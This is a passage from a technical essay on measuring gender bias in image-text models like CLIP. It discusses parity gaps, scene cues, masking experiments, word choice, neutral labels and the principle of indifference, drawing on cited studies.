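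Removing the people makes more sense for a test of indifference. Asano and colleagues made a version of ImageNet without people and published the list of images. They used only automatic detectors to find the people, so a few probably remain.

Removing images with people also changes the mix of objects. Yang and colleagues found faces in 59% of clothing images and 1.7% of bird images. Dropping every image with a face would reduce clothing from 4.4% of the dataset to 2.2% and raise birds from 5.3% to 6.3%. The gap could then change even if the model's average predictions for each kind of object stayed the same. To avoid this, researchers can calculate the gap in each class using only images without people, then average the gaps, weighting each class by its original share of the dataset.

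PASS is another option, with 1.4 million unlabelled photographs that people checked after automatic filtering. Asano and colleagues found more variety of places and objects in PASS than in ImageNet. However, its pictures with known locations come mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan. The checkers also flagged pictures with readable licence plates. This probably removed some cars, which CLIP associates with men. Asano and colleagues warn that mistaking PASS for a bias-free dataset could lead to false claims about fairness.

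No collection of images is neutral, because someone has to decide how many dogs, cars and dresses it contains. Even images without people may contain cues to gender, such as a dress on a hanger. If the gap between the average "man" and "woman" predictions stayed about the same on ImageNet, ImageNet without people and PASS, that would be much better evidence of a general lean toward one gender than a precise figure for ImageNet alone. If the gap changed sign between collections, that would suggest that the model's associations depend on the kind of object, so researchers would need results for each kind.

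### What a report should state

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets used in fairness research and found that poor documentation often leads to misuse. The information either doesn't exist or doesn't reach the people who need it. For example, many studies use the German Credit dataset to test for bias by sex, although earlier documentation shows that the dataset doesn't reliably identify people's sex.

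For ImageNet, most of the information exists. Russakovsky and colleagues published the class sizes in 2014, and Yang and colleagues released their face annotations. But the words "a random image from ImageNet" tell a reader nothing about dog breeds or about the 17% of images with faces. A report of a parity gap or preference rate should therefore state:

- the source of the images, including the version, the part of the dataset and the number of images (the version matters because Yang and colleagues also made copies of ImageNet with blurred or covered faces)
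- the share of images that show people, and whether this comes from faces, whole bodies or captions
- the weight of each class, ideally with a second result that gives broad groups such as dogs, vehicles and clothing equal weight
- separate results for images with and without people, each with its margin of error

Reporting results separately for images with and without faces would reduce precision only slightly. In a sample of 8,000 images, about 1,360 would show a face and 6,640 would not. At a preference rate of 85.5%, the margin of error would be about ±1.9 percentage points for the images with faces and about ±0.8 for the others.

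## Images with the person hidden or the background changed

The test on random images assumes that a picture without people contains no evidence about gender. Researchers came close to testing this assumption when they covered the people in photographs and trained a classifier to guess their perceived gender from the rest of the image. The classifier did better than chance, even when given only the picture's average colour. In other experiments, masking a few objects or blurring the background changed how biased a model appeared to be. Scenes therefore contain cues to gender, but whether a model should use them to score a picture without people, such as one of a car, remains an open question.

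### A captioning model trained to be unsure

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained captioning models to be indifferent between "man" and "woman", six years before the parity gap appeared. Such models describe photographs one word at a time, and they often chose between the two words based on the surroundings. One described a woman at a desk as a man, presumably because of her laptop. The training captions had a similar fault, since annotators sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender wasn't visible.

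The researchers made a copy of each training photograph in which a patch of the image's average colour covered the person. On such a masked image I′, they wanted the model to find "man" and "woman" equally likely, so they penalised the difference:

C(I′) = |p("woman" | I′) − p("man" | I′)|

The Appearance Confusion Loss sums C over the positions in each caption where the annotator wrote a gendered word, then averages these sums over the images.

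The loss is essentially the average absolute gap on masked images. Because it takes the absolute value for each image before averaging, opposite stereotypes cannot cancel as they can in the parity gap.

A model could minimise this loss by never distinguishing men from women. To prevent that, Burns and colleagues added a Confident Loss on the unmasked images. It is roughly p("man") / p("woman") for a photograph of a woman, and p("woman") / p("man") for a photograph of a man. The loss is low if the model clearly prefers the right word, even if it also gives a fairly high probability to "person". The full model, called Equalizer, combined both losses with the usual training for correct captions.

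They tested it on COCO photographs, first on a set with about three men for every woman and then on a balanced set with 500 images of each. The error is the share of images whose caption gave the wrong gender. Neutral words such as "person" did not count as errors. The last column shows how far the ratio of captions about women to captions about men was from the true ratio.

| Training | Error, original set | Error, balanced set | Distance from true ratio, balanced set |
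|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.83% | 19.30% | 0.51 |
| Women and men equally common in training | 12.85% | 18.30% | 0.47 |
| Confusion loss only | 9.62% | 13.90% | 0.40 |
| Confident loss only | 7.57% | 10.10% | 0.26 |
| Both losses (Equalizer) | 7.02% | 8.10% | 0.13 |

A shorter workshop version of *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) used a balanced set with clearer gender labels. The ordinary model wrote 0.597 captions about women for each caption about men, and Equalizer wrote 0.973.

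The confusion loss alone mostly replaced wrong words with neutral ones. On photographs of women in the original set, it reduced wrong captions from 34% to 25%, but the share of correct ones stayed at 46%. With both losses, 57% were correct and 13% wrong. Equalizer also used neutral words more often for men, and the share of men it correctly described as men fell from 75% to 59%.

This training reduced the model's skew toward men but did not eliminate it. On masked test images, Equalizer produced 1.98 captions about men for each one about a woman, compared with 3.45 without the confusion loss. The researchers' ideal ratio was 1.

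A model with a good overall ratio could also have a worse one for a particular object. In photographs with umbrellas, Equalizer's ratio of women to men differed from the true ratio by 2.34, compared with 1.07 for the ordinary model, although Equalizer's error on these images was lower (18% against 30%).

### Gender cues in colour, objects and background

Burns and colleagues treated masked images as containing no gender information. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how much such images still contain in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*. They trained classifiers to predict the perceived gender of people in COCO and OpenImages, another large photo collection, after removing different parts of each image.

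They report the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random image of a woman than to a random image of a man. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC on COCO | AUC on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| List of objects in the image | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| Image with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
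| Size and position of that rectangle only | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Average red, green and blue of the image | 58.0% | 59.1% |

The average-colour result uses only three numbers per photograph. Meister and colleagues think average colour helps predict gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up and have lighter skin. If so, part of the colour cue comes from the person and would be missing from a scene without people.

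The same is true of some objects. A tie is among the COCO objects most useful for predicting "male" and a handbag among those most useful for "female", but people usually wear or carry these. The result for the black rectangle better reflects the scene itself, because the rectangle covers much of what a person wears. The rectangle still shows the person's size and position, which slightly predict gender on their own because women tend to fill more of the picture.

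The results were nearly the same when the rectangles were white instead of black, and when the datasets had equal numbers of men and women. The classifiers were first trained on ImageNet, which might have introduced its own bias, so Meister and colleagues repeated the test with a network first trained on PASS, the collection of photographs without people. The AUC with the person covered was still 68.6%.

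In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on COCO and got an AUC of 63.4% with the people covered. Their classifier was weaker in general, reaching only 71.9% on whole images. They also trained a text classifier on captions with the gendered words made neutral, so that "a man sleeping with his cat" became "a person sleeping with their cat", and it reached 78.0%. People's activities and surroundings therefore predict their perceived gender fairly well.

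If the classifier's scores for men and for women each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, an AUC of 70.8% corresponds to guessing right only about 65% of the time in a set with equal numbers of men and women. The same calculation gives about 56% for average colour.

Some of the cues were also specific to one dataset. A classifier trained on COCO images with the people covered had an AUC of 70.7% on other COCO images but 60.7% on OpenImages, so it lost about half of its advantage over chance. In OpenImages, the ten objects most useful for predicting "male" include tiaras and cupboards, and those for "female" include shotguns and ambulances. These associations seem to come from how the images were collected rather than from real differences between men and women.

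Unlike most ImageNet images, all of these photographs showed a person before the researchers covered that person, so the cues are evidence about who was there. In a photograph of an empty parked car, cues could at most be evidence about who would have been there if anyone had.

It would be hard to make a test set without gender cues. Meister and colleagues examined an automatic method that erases the parts of an image most useful for predicting gender. About 77% of the erased pixels were in the background, and the method erased about a fifth of the background on average. A picture with every gender cue removed might show little of its original subject.

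### Masked objects and blurred backgrounds

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) left the people visible and changed what was around them, because scenes can contain cues that a model doesn't use. They used four sets of photographs labelled for perceived gender: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. In separate tests they blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background at three strengths, shifted the colours or changed the brightness. Human viewers still agreed with the original gender label for at least 99.5% of the strongly altered images.

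The researchers tested CLIP-type models by searching for gender-neutral descriptions such as "A photo of a doctor" among equal numbers of men and women. They recorded how far the 1,000 best matches departed from an even split, using a measure called MaxSkew:

MaxSkew = ln(share of the more common gender / 0.5)

This measure is 0 when the matches are evenly split between men and women, and about 0.18 when 60% of them show the same gender. For generative models, which answer questions in text, the measure is the rate of "Yes" answers for men minus the rate for women on questions such as "Is the person in this image selfish?" Both measures are closer to association bias than to representation bias, because they compare how a model treats pictures of men and women.

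Masking only 10% of the objects changed the bias score by an average of 16.6% for one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and 20.1% for the generative model LLaVA-OneVision. The largest changes came from blurring:

| Background blur | Largest change, CLIP-type models | Largest change, generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 43.09% | 175.42% |
| Strong | 51.01% | 202.74% |

Changing the brightness usually had little effect. Brightness was also the weakest predictor of gender in the photographs, which suggests that the scores changed because of gender cues, not merely because the images were edited.

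The largest percentages partly reflect small starting values. The 175% change came from the model mPLUG-Owl3, which answered "Yes" 0.92 percentage points more often for women than for men on the original COCO images and 2.53 points more often after weak blurring. The 203% change was from 0.65 to 1.97 points. The smaller percentages for CLIP-type models can represent larger biases. For the 43% change, the average MaxSkew rose from 0.180 to 0.250, which is roughly equivalent to the share of the more common gender rising from 60% to 64%.

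Hirota and colleagues focus on the size of the changes, but the direction is also informative. The table gives MaxSkew, multiplied by 100, for two of the five CLIP-type models.

| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/32: original | 10% of objects masked | Weak blur | SigLIP: original | 10% of objects masked | Weak blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 12.57 | 11.18 | 14.20 | 15.33 | 14.33 | 17.22 |
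| FACET | 15.98 | 12.73 | 17.16 | 17.55 | 17.28 | 19.44 |
| MIAP | 20.40 | 17.09 | 21.30 | 24.46 | 23.70 | 26.18 |
| PHASE | 18.03 | 15.81 | 24.95 | 20.60 | 20.03 | 24.74 |

Masking objects lowered the score in every case, and blurring the background raised it. The other three models show the same pattern on all four datasets. The drop is expected if objects linked to men or women contribute to the bias. The increase is harder to explain this way, because blurring also removes cues. Perhaps a model that can't use the background to find a doctor relies more on the person, including the person's perceived gender. In that case the background would normally reduce the bias.

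Changing the images could also change which model looked least biased. On the original FACET images, the generative model Qwen2-VL had the smallest bias of the five models whose scores were clearly different from zero. After the researchers masked objects, it had the second largest.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that existing tests partly measure how models respond to objects and backgrounds. They recommend reporting each bias score with its average percentage change when these are altered. They would trust a score of 0.05 that changes by 10% more than one of 0.03 that changes by 50%. This makes sense for large scores, but a percentage penalises models whose bias is close to zero. If a parity gap moved from 0.01 to 0.03, the change would be 200%, although both values are small. Reporting the absolute change would be better for the parity gap.

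Smith and colleagues instead changed the person and kept the background. They used an image editor to make a male and a female version of the person in each of 3,973 COCO photographs, so that men and women appeared equally often in each setting. MaxSkew among the 25 best matches fell from 0.27 to 0.23 for CLIP, and scores for the five models they tested became more alike, ranging from 0.22 to 0.24 instead of 0.23 to 0.29. They infer that much of the bias measured on natural photographs comes from the link between gender and background. But most of the score remained, and some of it would remain even without bias, since 25 random images rarely split evenly.

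They also scored a search method that could not have learned any stereotypes. It ranked captions by the words they shared with the query, after the researchers had replaced the gendered words. On COCO its MaxSkew was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for CLIP and 0.15 for random ranking. A search for skateboarding finds mostly men if most of the skateboarders in the collection are men. This problem affects tests that compare pictures of men with pictures of women. The parity gap needs no gender labels, so it avoids the problem on images without people, but a model's score for those images can still depend on which objects they show.

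### The case for using the scene

Men make up 69.2% of the labelled COCO images that Meister and colleagues used. If the person in one of these images were hidden, 0.692 would therefore be a more accurate estimate than 0.5 of the probability that the person is a man, even without looking at the scene. The scene would then raise or lower the estimate for each image.

An accurate forecaster here means one whose probabilities are calibrated and make full use of the cues. The average of calibrated probabilities equals the true share, so this forecaster's average p("man") would be 0.692 and its parity gap would be

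0.692 − 0.308 = 0.384

Its preference rate would be even higher. The table shows how often an accurate forecaster would give "man" a probability above one half, assuming an AUC of 70.8% and the same normal distributions as before.

| Share of men among the hidden people | Average p("man") | Parity gap | Preference rate for "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 61% |
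| 69.2% | 0.692 | 0.38 | 87% |

The last figure is close to the preference rates of about 85% that the SigLIP models had on ImageNet. Learning who usually appears in photographs could explain those rates, but this depends heavily on the share of men in the training data. In the public web dataset LAION-400M, men made up about 55% of the people with a clear gender label. If the SigLIP training data were similar, accurate forecasting would explain a rate of about 61%, which leaves most of the lean unexplained.

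The principle of indifference does not rule out using the scene to predict a hidden person's gender. Eva's *Principles of Indifference*, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite for the principle, states that a rational agent should give n possibilities a probability of 1/n each "in the absence of any relevant evidence". A skateboard or a kitchen is relevant evidence, so someone who accepts the principle can still reject a forecast of one half for most scenes.

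The principle itself also has a well-known problem. Eva gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides up to 2 feet long. With no other information, a side seems equally likely to be shorter or longer than 1 foot, so each gets a probability of 1/2. But the area of a face is between 0 and 4 square feet, and if we divide this range into four equal parts and treat them as equally likely, an area below 1 square foot gets a probability of 1/4. A cube has sides shorter than 1 foot exactly when its faces are smaller than 1 square foot, so the same possibility has received two different probabilities.

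Similarly, "man" and "woman" each get one half only because the test has two labels. Eva argues for a version of the principle of indifference in which an agent may decline to compare some possibilities, but a classifier that has to divide its output between two words can't do this.

### The case for ignoring the scene

On the opposing view, a model should not apply facts about groups where they would be unfair or irrelevant. Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, describe the conflict with two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom is a doctor and the other a nurse. If nothing else is known, Jonathan is more likely to be the doctor under the base rate principle, because of the proportions of men and women in these jobs. Under the fairness principle, the two should be treated as equally likely to be the doctor. Both principles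 become irrelevant once facts about the two individuals settle who is the doctor.

When a photograph shows the person, the relevant facts are available, so models should use the person's appearance rather than the surroundings. Burns and colleagues' ordinary captioning model, which relied on the surroundings, gave the wrong gender for 34% of the women but only 4% of the men. Relying on what is typical mostly hurt women, who were the minority in the data.

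Fairness less obviously matters when the picture shows an empty car. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017), in *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion*, point out that using general facts about objects, such as what spoons are usually made of, can make a judgement more or less accurate but violates nobody's rights. Similarly, a score of 0.73 for "man" on a picture of an empty car doesn't wrong anyone in the picture, because nobody is in it.

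The model may use the same association when a person is present. If a car raises the score for "man", the model may have more trouble recognising a woman standing beside it. How well the score for an empty car predicts such errors depends on how much the model relies on the car once the person is visible, which the parity gap does not measure.

A picture of an empty car also has no hidden person in it, so a forecast has no right answer to match. Someone who wants models to ignore the scene can conclude that facts about drivers have no bearing on the picture. But then 0.5 is no more accurate than 0.73, and the reason for preferring 0.5 has to come from what the labels are for or from the harm the association could do elsewhere.

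Datasets also differ, which is a more practical reason for caution. A cue that predicts gender in COCO may be much weaker in OpenImages, and a model that has learned it will make more mistakes when the photographs change. Burns and colleagues' ordinary model made far more errors on the balanced test set than on the original one, while Equalizer's error rose only slightly. A supporter of using the scene could reply that the model needs better statistics, or should give weak cues less weight, and that neither requires a score of exactly one half.

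### The target decides the result

The parity gap can't settle this disagreement, because treating zero as the best value assumes that "man" and "woman" should have equal averages. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' definition of representation bias allows any target. One can see the effect of a different target by comparing the accurate forecaster with a model that always gives each word a probability of one half, using COCO images with the person covered, of which 69.2% show men.

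| Model | Average p("man") | Representation bias, target 0.5 | Representation bias, target 0.692 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.192 |
| Accurate forecaster | 0.692 | 0.192 | 0 |

The models behave the same way in both columns. Only the target differs, and the two sides disagree about whether it should be 0.5 or 0.692.

If half the hidden people were men and half were women, both models would have a parity gap of zero. The accurate forecaster would still use the scene in every image, and its average absolute gap would be about 0.30. The parity gap would therefore not detect the behaviour that one side wants models to avoid. The 2018 loss would detect it, but using that loss also means assuming that the two words should be equally likely.

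Researchers could at least find out what kind of lean SigLIP has by running it on COCO images with the person covered and comparing each score for "man" with the hidden person's label. If high scores went mostly to images of men, the model would be using real regularities in scenes. If scores were high everywhere and unrelated to the labels, the model would have a general preference for one word, which couldn't be defended as accurate.

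The first result would not settle whether the model should use those regularities. Meister and colleagues leave such decisions to the people who build and use a system, who have to consider which cues are acceptable for a given purpose. Burns and colleagues raise the same question about the person's clothing. Equalizer could still use a dress, for example, to choose "woman", which they note may be inappropriate for some applications.

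## Which words are compared, and whether "neither" is an answer

After choosing a target, a tester has to choose which words to compare. The 2024 study compared "man" with "woman", the report on 100 billion pairs compared "Male" with "Female", and the SigLIP 2 report describes a preference for "men" over "women". A text encoder gives each word its own vector, and training doesn't guarantee that these pairs will give the same result, even though people treat them as near synonyms.

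None of the pairs includes a word for a picture that shows nobody. Adding such a word changes both the scores and the probabilities that follow from the principle of indifference.

### Each word's average similarity

Some words are closer than others to images in general. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of image x and word t is their dot product, x · t. The average similarity of "man" to a set of images is then the dot product of its vector with the average image vector x̄, and the average difference between the two words is

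x̄ · [t("man") − t("woman")]

The average difference in similarity between "man" and "woman" is calculated over the whole sample and depends on the choice of words. At a high temperature, it almost determines the parity gap, because p("man") − p("woman") is roughly the difference in similarity divided by 2T when that difference is small relative to T. An average difference of 0.005 at T = 0.1 gives a gap of about 0.025, regardless of which images lean toward which word.

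The preference rate also depends on which words are compared. In the constructed example below, three pairs of words give the same ranking of the images, from most male to most female. For each pair, the difference in similarity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, and only the average differs between pairs.

| Pair | Average similarity, male word | Average similarity, female word | Preference rate for the male word |
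|---|---|---|---|
| "man" / "woman" | 0.205 | 0.200 | 69% |
| "Male" / "Female" | 0.212 | 0.200 | 88% |
| "men" / "women" | 0.197 | 0.200 | 38% |

A model like this gives three very different results even though its associations between objects and gender stay the same. If a real model behaved this way, its preference for "Male" would reflect the word itself much more than the model's associations with men.

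People writing captions also use "male" and "female" for animals, unlike "man" and "woman", and ImageNet has many pictures of animals. It has separate classes for cocks and hens, and others for drakes and rams. A high score for "Male" on a picture of a drake is correct, but a high score for "man" is not. These few classes can't explain a rate of 85%, but the sex of many other birds and mammals is visible too, so comparing "Male" with "Female" measures something slightly different from comparing "man" with "woman".

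### Why some words score higher

One possible cause is how often a word appears in the training captions. Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, came across this while trying to choose good caption templates automatically. They first scored each template by the highest similarity it produced for each image, averaged over the images. Four of the top ten templates for ImageNet contained the word "person", such as "a example of a person using {}", although hardly any ImageNet classes are kinds of people.

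Allingham and colleagues suggest two causes. Words that are frequent in the training data may score highly whatever an image shows, and "man", "woman", "men" and "women" are all among the 100 most frequent words in LAION-400M. The test images may also contain people in the background, which would make "person" fit them regardless of their class.

A word's frequency only weakly predicts its average score on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.09, so frequency accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Word counts alone are therefore not enough to predict whether "man" or "woman" will have the higher average.

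To correct the scores, Allingham and colleagues measured each template's average on 20,000 web images and on the test images, and subtracted the mean of the two. If we instead subtracted the full test-image average for "man" and "woman", the average difference in similarity, which is what the test measures, would be exactly zero for every model. This is a version of the constant-offset correction that removed classifier D's gap.

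Whether to subtract a word's average prediction depends on why that average is high or low. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach*, faced this problem when they used CLIP to label images without human help. CLIP predicts some classes more often than others, for two reasons. The first is what they call name bias, which means that CLIP scores some names too low, such as an aircraft model named without its manufacturer. The second is that some classes really are more common in the images. Both act like a constant added to a class's score, and the text alone is not enough to distinguish them.

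Tang and colleagues use the images to decide whether to keep an imbalance between classes. They first adjust the constants until every class has the same total probability. Starting from these adjusted predictions, they then group similar images and check whether the original imbalance comes back. If it mostly does, they treat it as real and keep it; otherwise they remove it.

Their method would work on photographs of men and women, where each group has a true size to recover, but not on pictures of gravel and parked cars, which contain no men or women. For such pictures, a constant lean towards "man" must come from the model and the words being compared. It still violates indifference, but one would want to see it with several pairs of words before calling it a lean towards men.

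The sentence template around the word also matters. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) found that templates improve accuracy overall but add their own bias, and that CLIP misclassifies some images with a template that it classifies correctly from the bare class name. A template can change the gap between "man" and "woman" only if it affects one word's score more than the other's.

Even a repair with no connection to gender could move it. Some researchers try to bring the image vectors and the text vectors closer together by shifting both along g, the average image vector minus the average text vector. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show that a shift of strength α changes the score of each label t by a different amount, −α(g · t), apart from terms that are equal for all labels. For the gender test, the difference between the two scores changes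 on every image by

−α g · [t("man") − t("woman")]

before the vectors are rescaled to length 1. With a strong shift, the labels that this term favoured did receive more predictions on all ten datasets that Sato and colleagues tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. This concerns models after the shift and does not show where an unmodified model's lean comes from. But it means that two versions of a model with the same associations could have different parity gaps.

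Wording may matter less than all this suggests. *SCALEX* (2025) measured how differently an image generator treats the male and female versions of prompts about many professions. Replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man", with pronouns, or with a phrase like "a doctor who is a woman" gave very similar patterns across professions, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92.

However, adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. In the example of three pairs above, any two pairs could correlate perfectly even though the preference rates ranged from 38% to 88%. The *SCALEX* result therefore supports comparing associations, but not average leans, across studies that used different words. A tester can easily check whether wording affects the average lean by running the same images with several pairs and templates and reporting every result. If "man", "men" and "Male" all win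 by similar margins, the wording is unlikely to explain the lean.

### Letting CLIP choose "person"

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, gave CLIP an option besides the two genders. They borrowed the idea of markedness from linguistics, where the basic form of a word, such as "lion", is unmarked and a form with something added, such as "lioness", is marked. Speakers tend to leave unmarked what they regard as normal. Wolfe and Caliskan asked whether CLIP marks women's gender more often than men's.

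They used the 86,744 training images of FairFace, which crowd workers had labelled by perceived gender, age and race. For each image they compared the caption "a photo of a person" with captions that added a gender label before "person". An image counted as unmarked if the plain caption had a higher similarity to it than both gendered ones, whether or not CLIP got the gender right. They removed images of men at random until there were as many men as women, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

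CLIP left 26.7% of the men unmarked and 15.2% of the women. The difference was present in every age group, but age itself had a larger effect:

| Perceived age | Men and boys unmarked | Women and girls unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 59.0% | 38.1% |
| 10–19 | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| Over 70 | 51.1% | 39.2% |

CLIP was most likely to mark gender for women in their thirties, at 91.5%. The high rates of "person" for children may be partly because a small child's gender is often hard to see. "Person" would then be both the default description of a man and the answer when gender is unclear.

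The contrast was much larger for race. CLIP preferred "a photo of a person" to any racial label for 47.9% of White people, but for fewer than 2% of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people.

The gender result is less certain than the race result. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, repeated the measurement with the same version of CLIP on three sets of faces. Two sets contain real photographs, and the third, CausalFace, contains synthetic faces that differ in one attribute at a time.

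| Share unmarked | FairFace | UTKFace | CausalFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.0% | 20.8% | 2.9% |
| Women | 0.0% | 11.6% | 6.6% |
| White people | 54.1% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Black people | 3.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Asian people | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

White people were unmarked far more often than others in all three sets. Men were unmarked more often than women only in UTKFace, and women were unmarked more often in CausalFace. On FairFace both rates were zero, though Wolfe and Caliskan had found 26.7% for men and 15.2% for women.

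The wording of the gender labels is a more likely cause of this than two other differences in method. "A photo of a male person" is an awkward phrase that few captions contain, and a more natural one such as "a photo of a man" might beat "a photo of a person" nearly every time. If so, the share of men whom CLIP leaves unmarked depends heavily on the phrase that competes with "person". Hausladen and colleagues also compared "person" only with the label for the image's own group, but having fewer competitors should make "person" win more often, not less. They used only adults too, which should lower the rates but not to zero, since Wolfe and Caliskan still found unmarked women in their thirties.

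### What a forced choice hides

With only two gender words, a tester can't tell whether the model would have chosen neither. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) gives an early example of how much a missing label can matter. It had CLIP classify FairFace images using labels that combined race and gender, along with some crime-related and non-human labels. CLIP put 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 into the crime-related or non-human categories. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 14.7%, while the figure for people in their thirties only fell from 13.9% to 13.4%.

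The effect of a third label on the parity gap is easy to work out. In a softmax, adding a label does not change the ratio between the other two. So for each image,

new gap = (1 − p(third label)) × old gap

The car has similarities of 0.21 to "man" and 0.20 to "woman". If we add a neutral label with a similarity of 0.22, then at T = 0.01 the neutral label gets a probability of 0.67, "man" 0.24 and "woman" 0.09. The gap between "man" and "woman" shrinks from 0.46 to 0.15, although "man" is still 2.7 times as probable as "woman".

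The average can even change sign, because images on which the neutral label does well now count for less. Imagine a sample that is half cars and half dresses on hangers:

| | Gap with two labels | Probability of the neutral label | Gap with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | +0.46 | 0.95 | +0.02 |
| Dresses | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| Average | +0.08 | | −0.09 |

When the only labels are "man" and "woman", the model leans slightly towards "man". Adding "neither" makes the same model lean slightly towards "woman", because it mostly labels cars "neither" but doesn't do the same for dresses. The two-label version measures which gender word scores higher when one is required, while the three-label version comes closer to measuring which words a user would see if the model could also answer "neither".

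"Person" is a poor choice for the neutral label because it is wrong for an empty car and may not be neutral between men and women. Suppose CLIP labelled men and women "person" at the rates that Wolfe and Caliskan found, and always labelled the rest with the correct perceived gender. Out of 100 men and 100 women, it would label about 73 people as male and 85 as female. Counting gendered labels would suggest a lean towards women, but only because CLIP labelled more of the men "person".

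Image generators show a similar pattern. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Ghosh and Caliskan, in which the images that Stable Diffusion made for "a person" were most similar to light-skinned Western men and least similar to nonbinary people and people from outside the West. Adding "person" as an answer could make a model with this default look less biased towards "man", because "person" would take most of its probability from images that otherwise lean towards "man".

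A label such as "a photo with no people" avoids the problem in principle. But its average similarity is unknown, and contrastive models may handle "no" badly. A tester should therefore first check that this label ranks first for empty scenes and not for portraits.

### One half, one third or one quarter

A missing label also affects the argument that one half is the right score. The principle of indifference gives "man" and "woman" 1/2 each if they are the only options, but 1/3 each if "nobody" is a third option. The classic objection to the principle, which the cubes also illustrate, is that its answer depends on how one divides the options.

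One could also split the choice into two steps, first asking whether anyone is in the picture and, if so, whether that person is a man or a woman. Or one could first ask whether the picture shows a man and, if not, whether it shows a woman or nobody.

| Division of the options | "man" | "woman" | Parity gap | Representation bias, target 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man, woman | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
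| man, woman, nobody | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| somebody or nobody, then man or woman | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| man or no man, then woman or nobody | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The objection is weaker against the parity gap than against representation bias. The parity gap is zero under the first three divisions. Only the last division gives the two words different probabilities, and it already treats men and women differently. A defender of the test can reply that swapping "man" and "woman" should not change a fair division.

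Some philosophers have defended the principle by arguing that it applies only to certain privileged divisions. Eva notes that critics have attacked this approach at length, and assumes instead that an acceptable principle must treat all divisions alike. Liu's *How to be indifferent* defends the original principle, arguing that the problem of dividing options is one case of a broader dispute over whether a body of evidence always determines a single rational set of probabilities. Philosophers who deny that evidence always does this already accept that different probabilities can be reasonable on the same evidence, and their opponents already have to explain how to find the right ones.

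If "nobody" is an option, a good model should give it a probability near 1 for a picture of an empty car, because the picture clearly shows nobody. It should not give "nobody" 1/3, as it would if it treated "man", "woman" and "nobody" as equally likely. The gender test needs the principle of indifference only because it leaves out the right answer.

### Equal confidence and no comparison

Eva himself argues against the usual form of the principle. He distinguishes being equally confident in two possibilities from making no comparison between them. Someone who has counted the balls in an urn and found 50 red and 50 black is equally confident of drawing either colour, while someone who knows nothing about the urn may have no view about which is more likely.

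Eva first tries replacing equal probabilities with equal confidence. This removes the contradiction between 1/2 and 1/3, because there are no longer any numbers to conflict, but it leads to an absurd result. Translated to the gender test, the argument has three steps:

1. With the options "man", "woman" and "nobody", one must be equally confident in "man" and "woman".
2. With the options "man" and "woman or nobody", one must be equally confident in these two.
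3. Equal confidence carries over from one pair to the next, so one must be equally confident in "woman" and in "woman or nobody".

But "woman or nobody" is true whenever "woman" is, and in other cases too. Eva makes the same point with a bet on the cubes. Someone who followed this rule, and who would win a million dollars if a face measures between 1 and 2 square feet, would refuse to pay even a cent to extend that range to between 1 and 4.

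He therefore recommends making no comparison when there is no evidence. The third step then fails, because a person can have no view on how "man" compares with "woman", and none on how "man" compares with "woman or nobody", and still be more confident in "woman or nobody" than in "woman". Eva proves that, given some modest assumptions, someone with no evidence should rank one claim at least as high as another only where logic requires it.

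A score of 0.5 poorly represents having made no comparison between two options. If the options are exactly equal, the slightest evidence for one breaks the tie, and a softmax likewise moves from 0.50 to 0.51 when one similarity rises by a tiny amount. Someone who has not compared the options need not form a preference because of such a small change. A rule that treats small differences as no preference, like the one Belem and colleagues used for sentences, is closer to what Eva describes, and so is a classifier that can decline to answer.

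A model might also give "man" and "woman" 0.5 each for different reasons. It might do so for a picture of gravel because nothing in it suggests either, for a wedding photograph because it shows one of each, and for a portrait because the model can't recognise gender. Only the first reason is indifference in the absence of evidence.

A score of 0.5 is still a reasonable target for a classifier with two labels, because when the two scores must add up to 1, only equal scores favour neither word. Eva's absurd result arises from applying the rule to several divisions at once, whereas a test with one fixed pair uses only one. Eva's argument does undermine the inference that a model that outputs 0.5 has withheld judgement.

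### People whom two words leave out

A test with only two gender words leaves out nonbinary people and could encourage the view that gender is visible in a picture. Wolfe and Caliskan state that they do not endorse dividing people into two genders. They used FairFace's categories because these are widely used.

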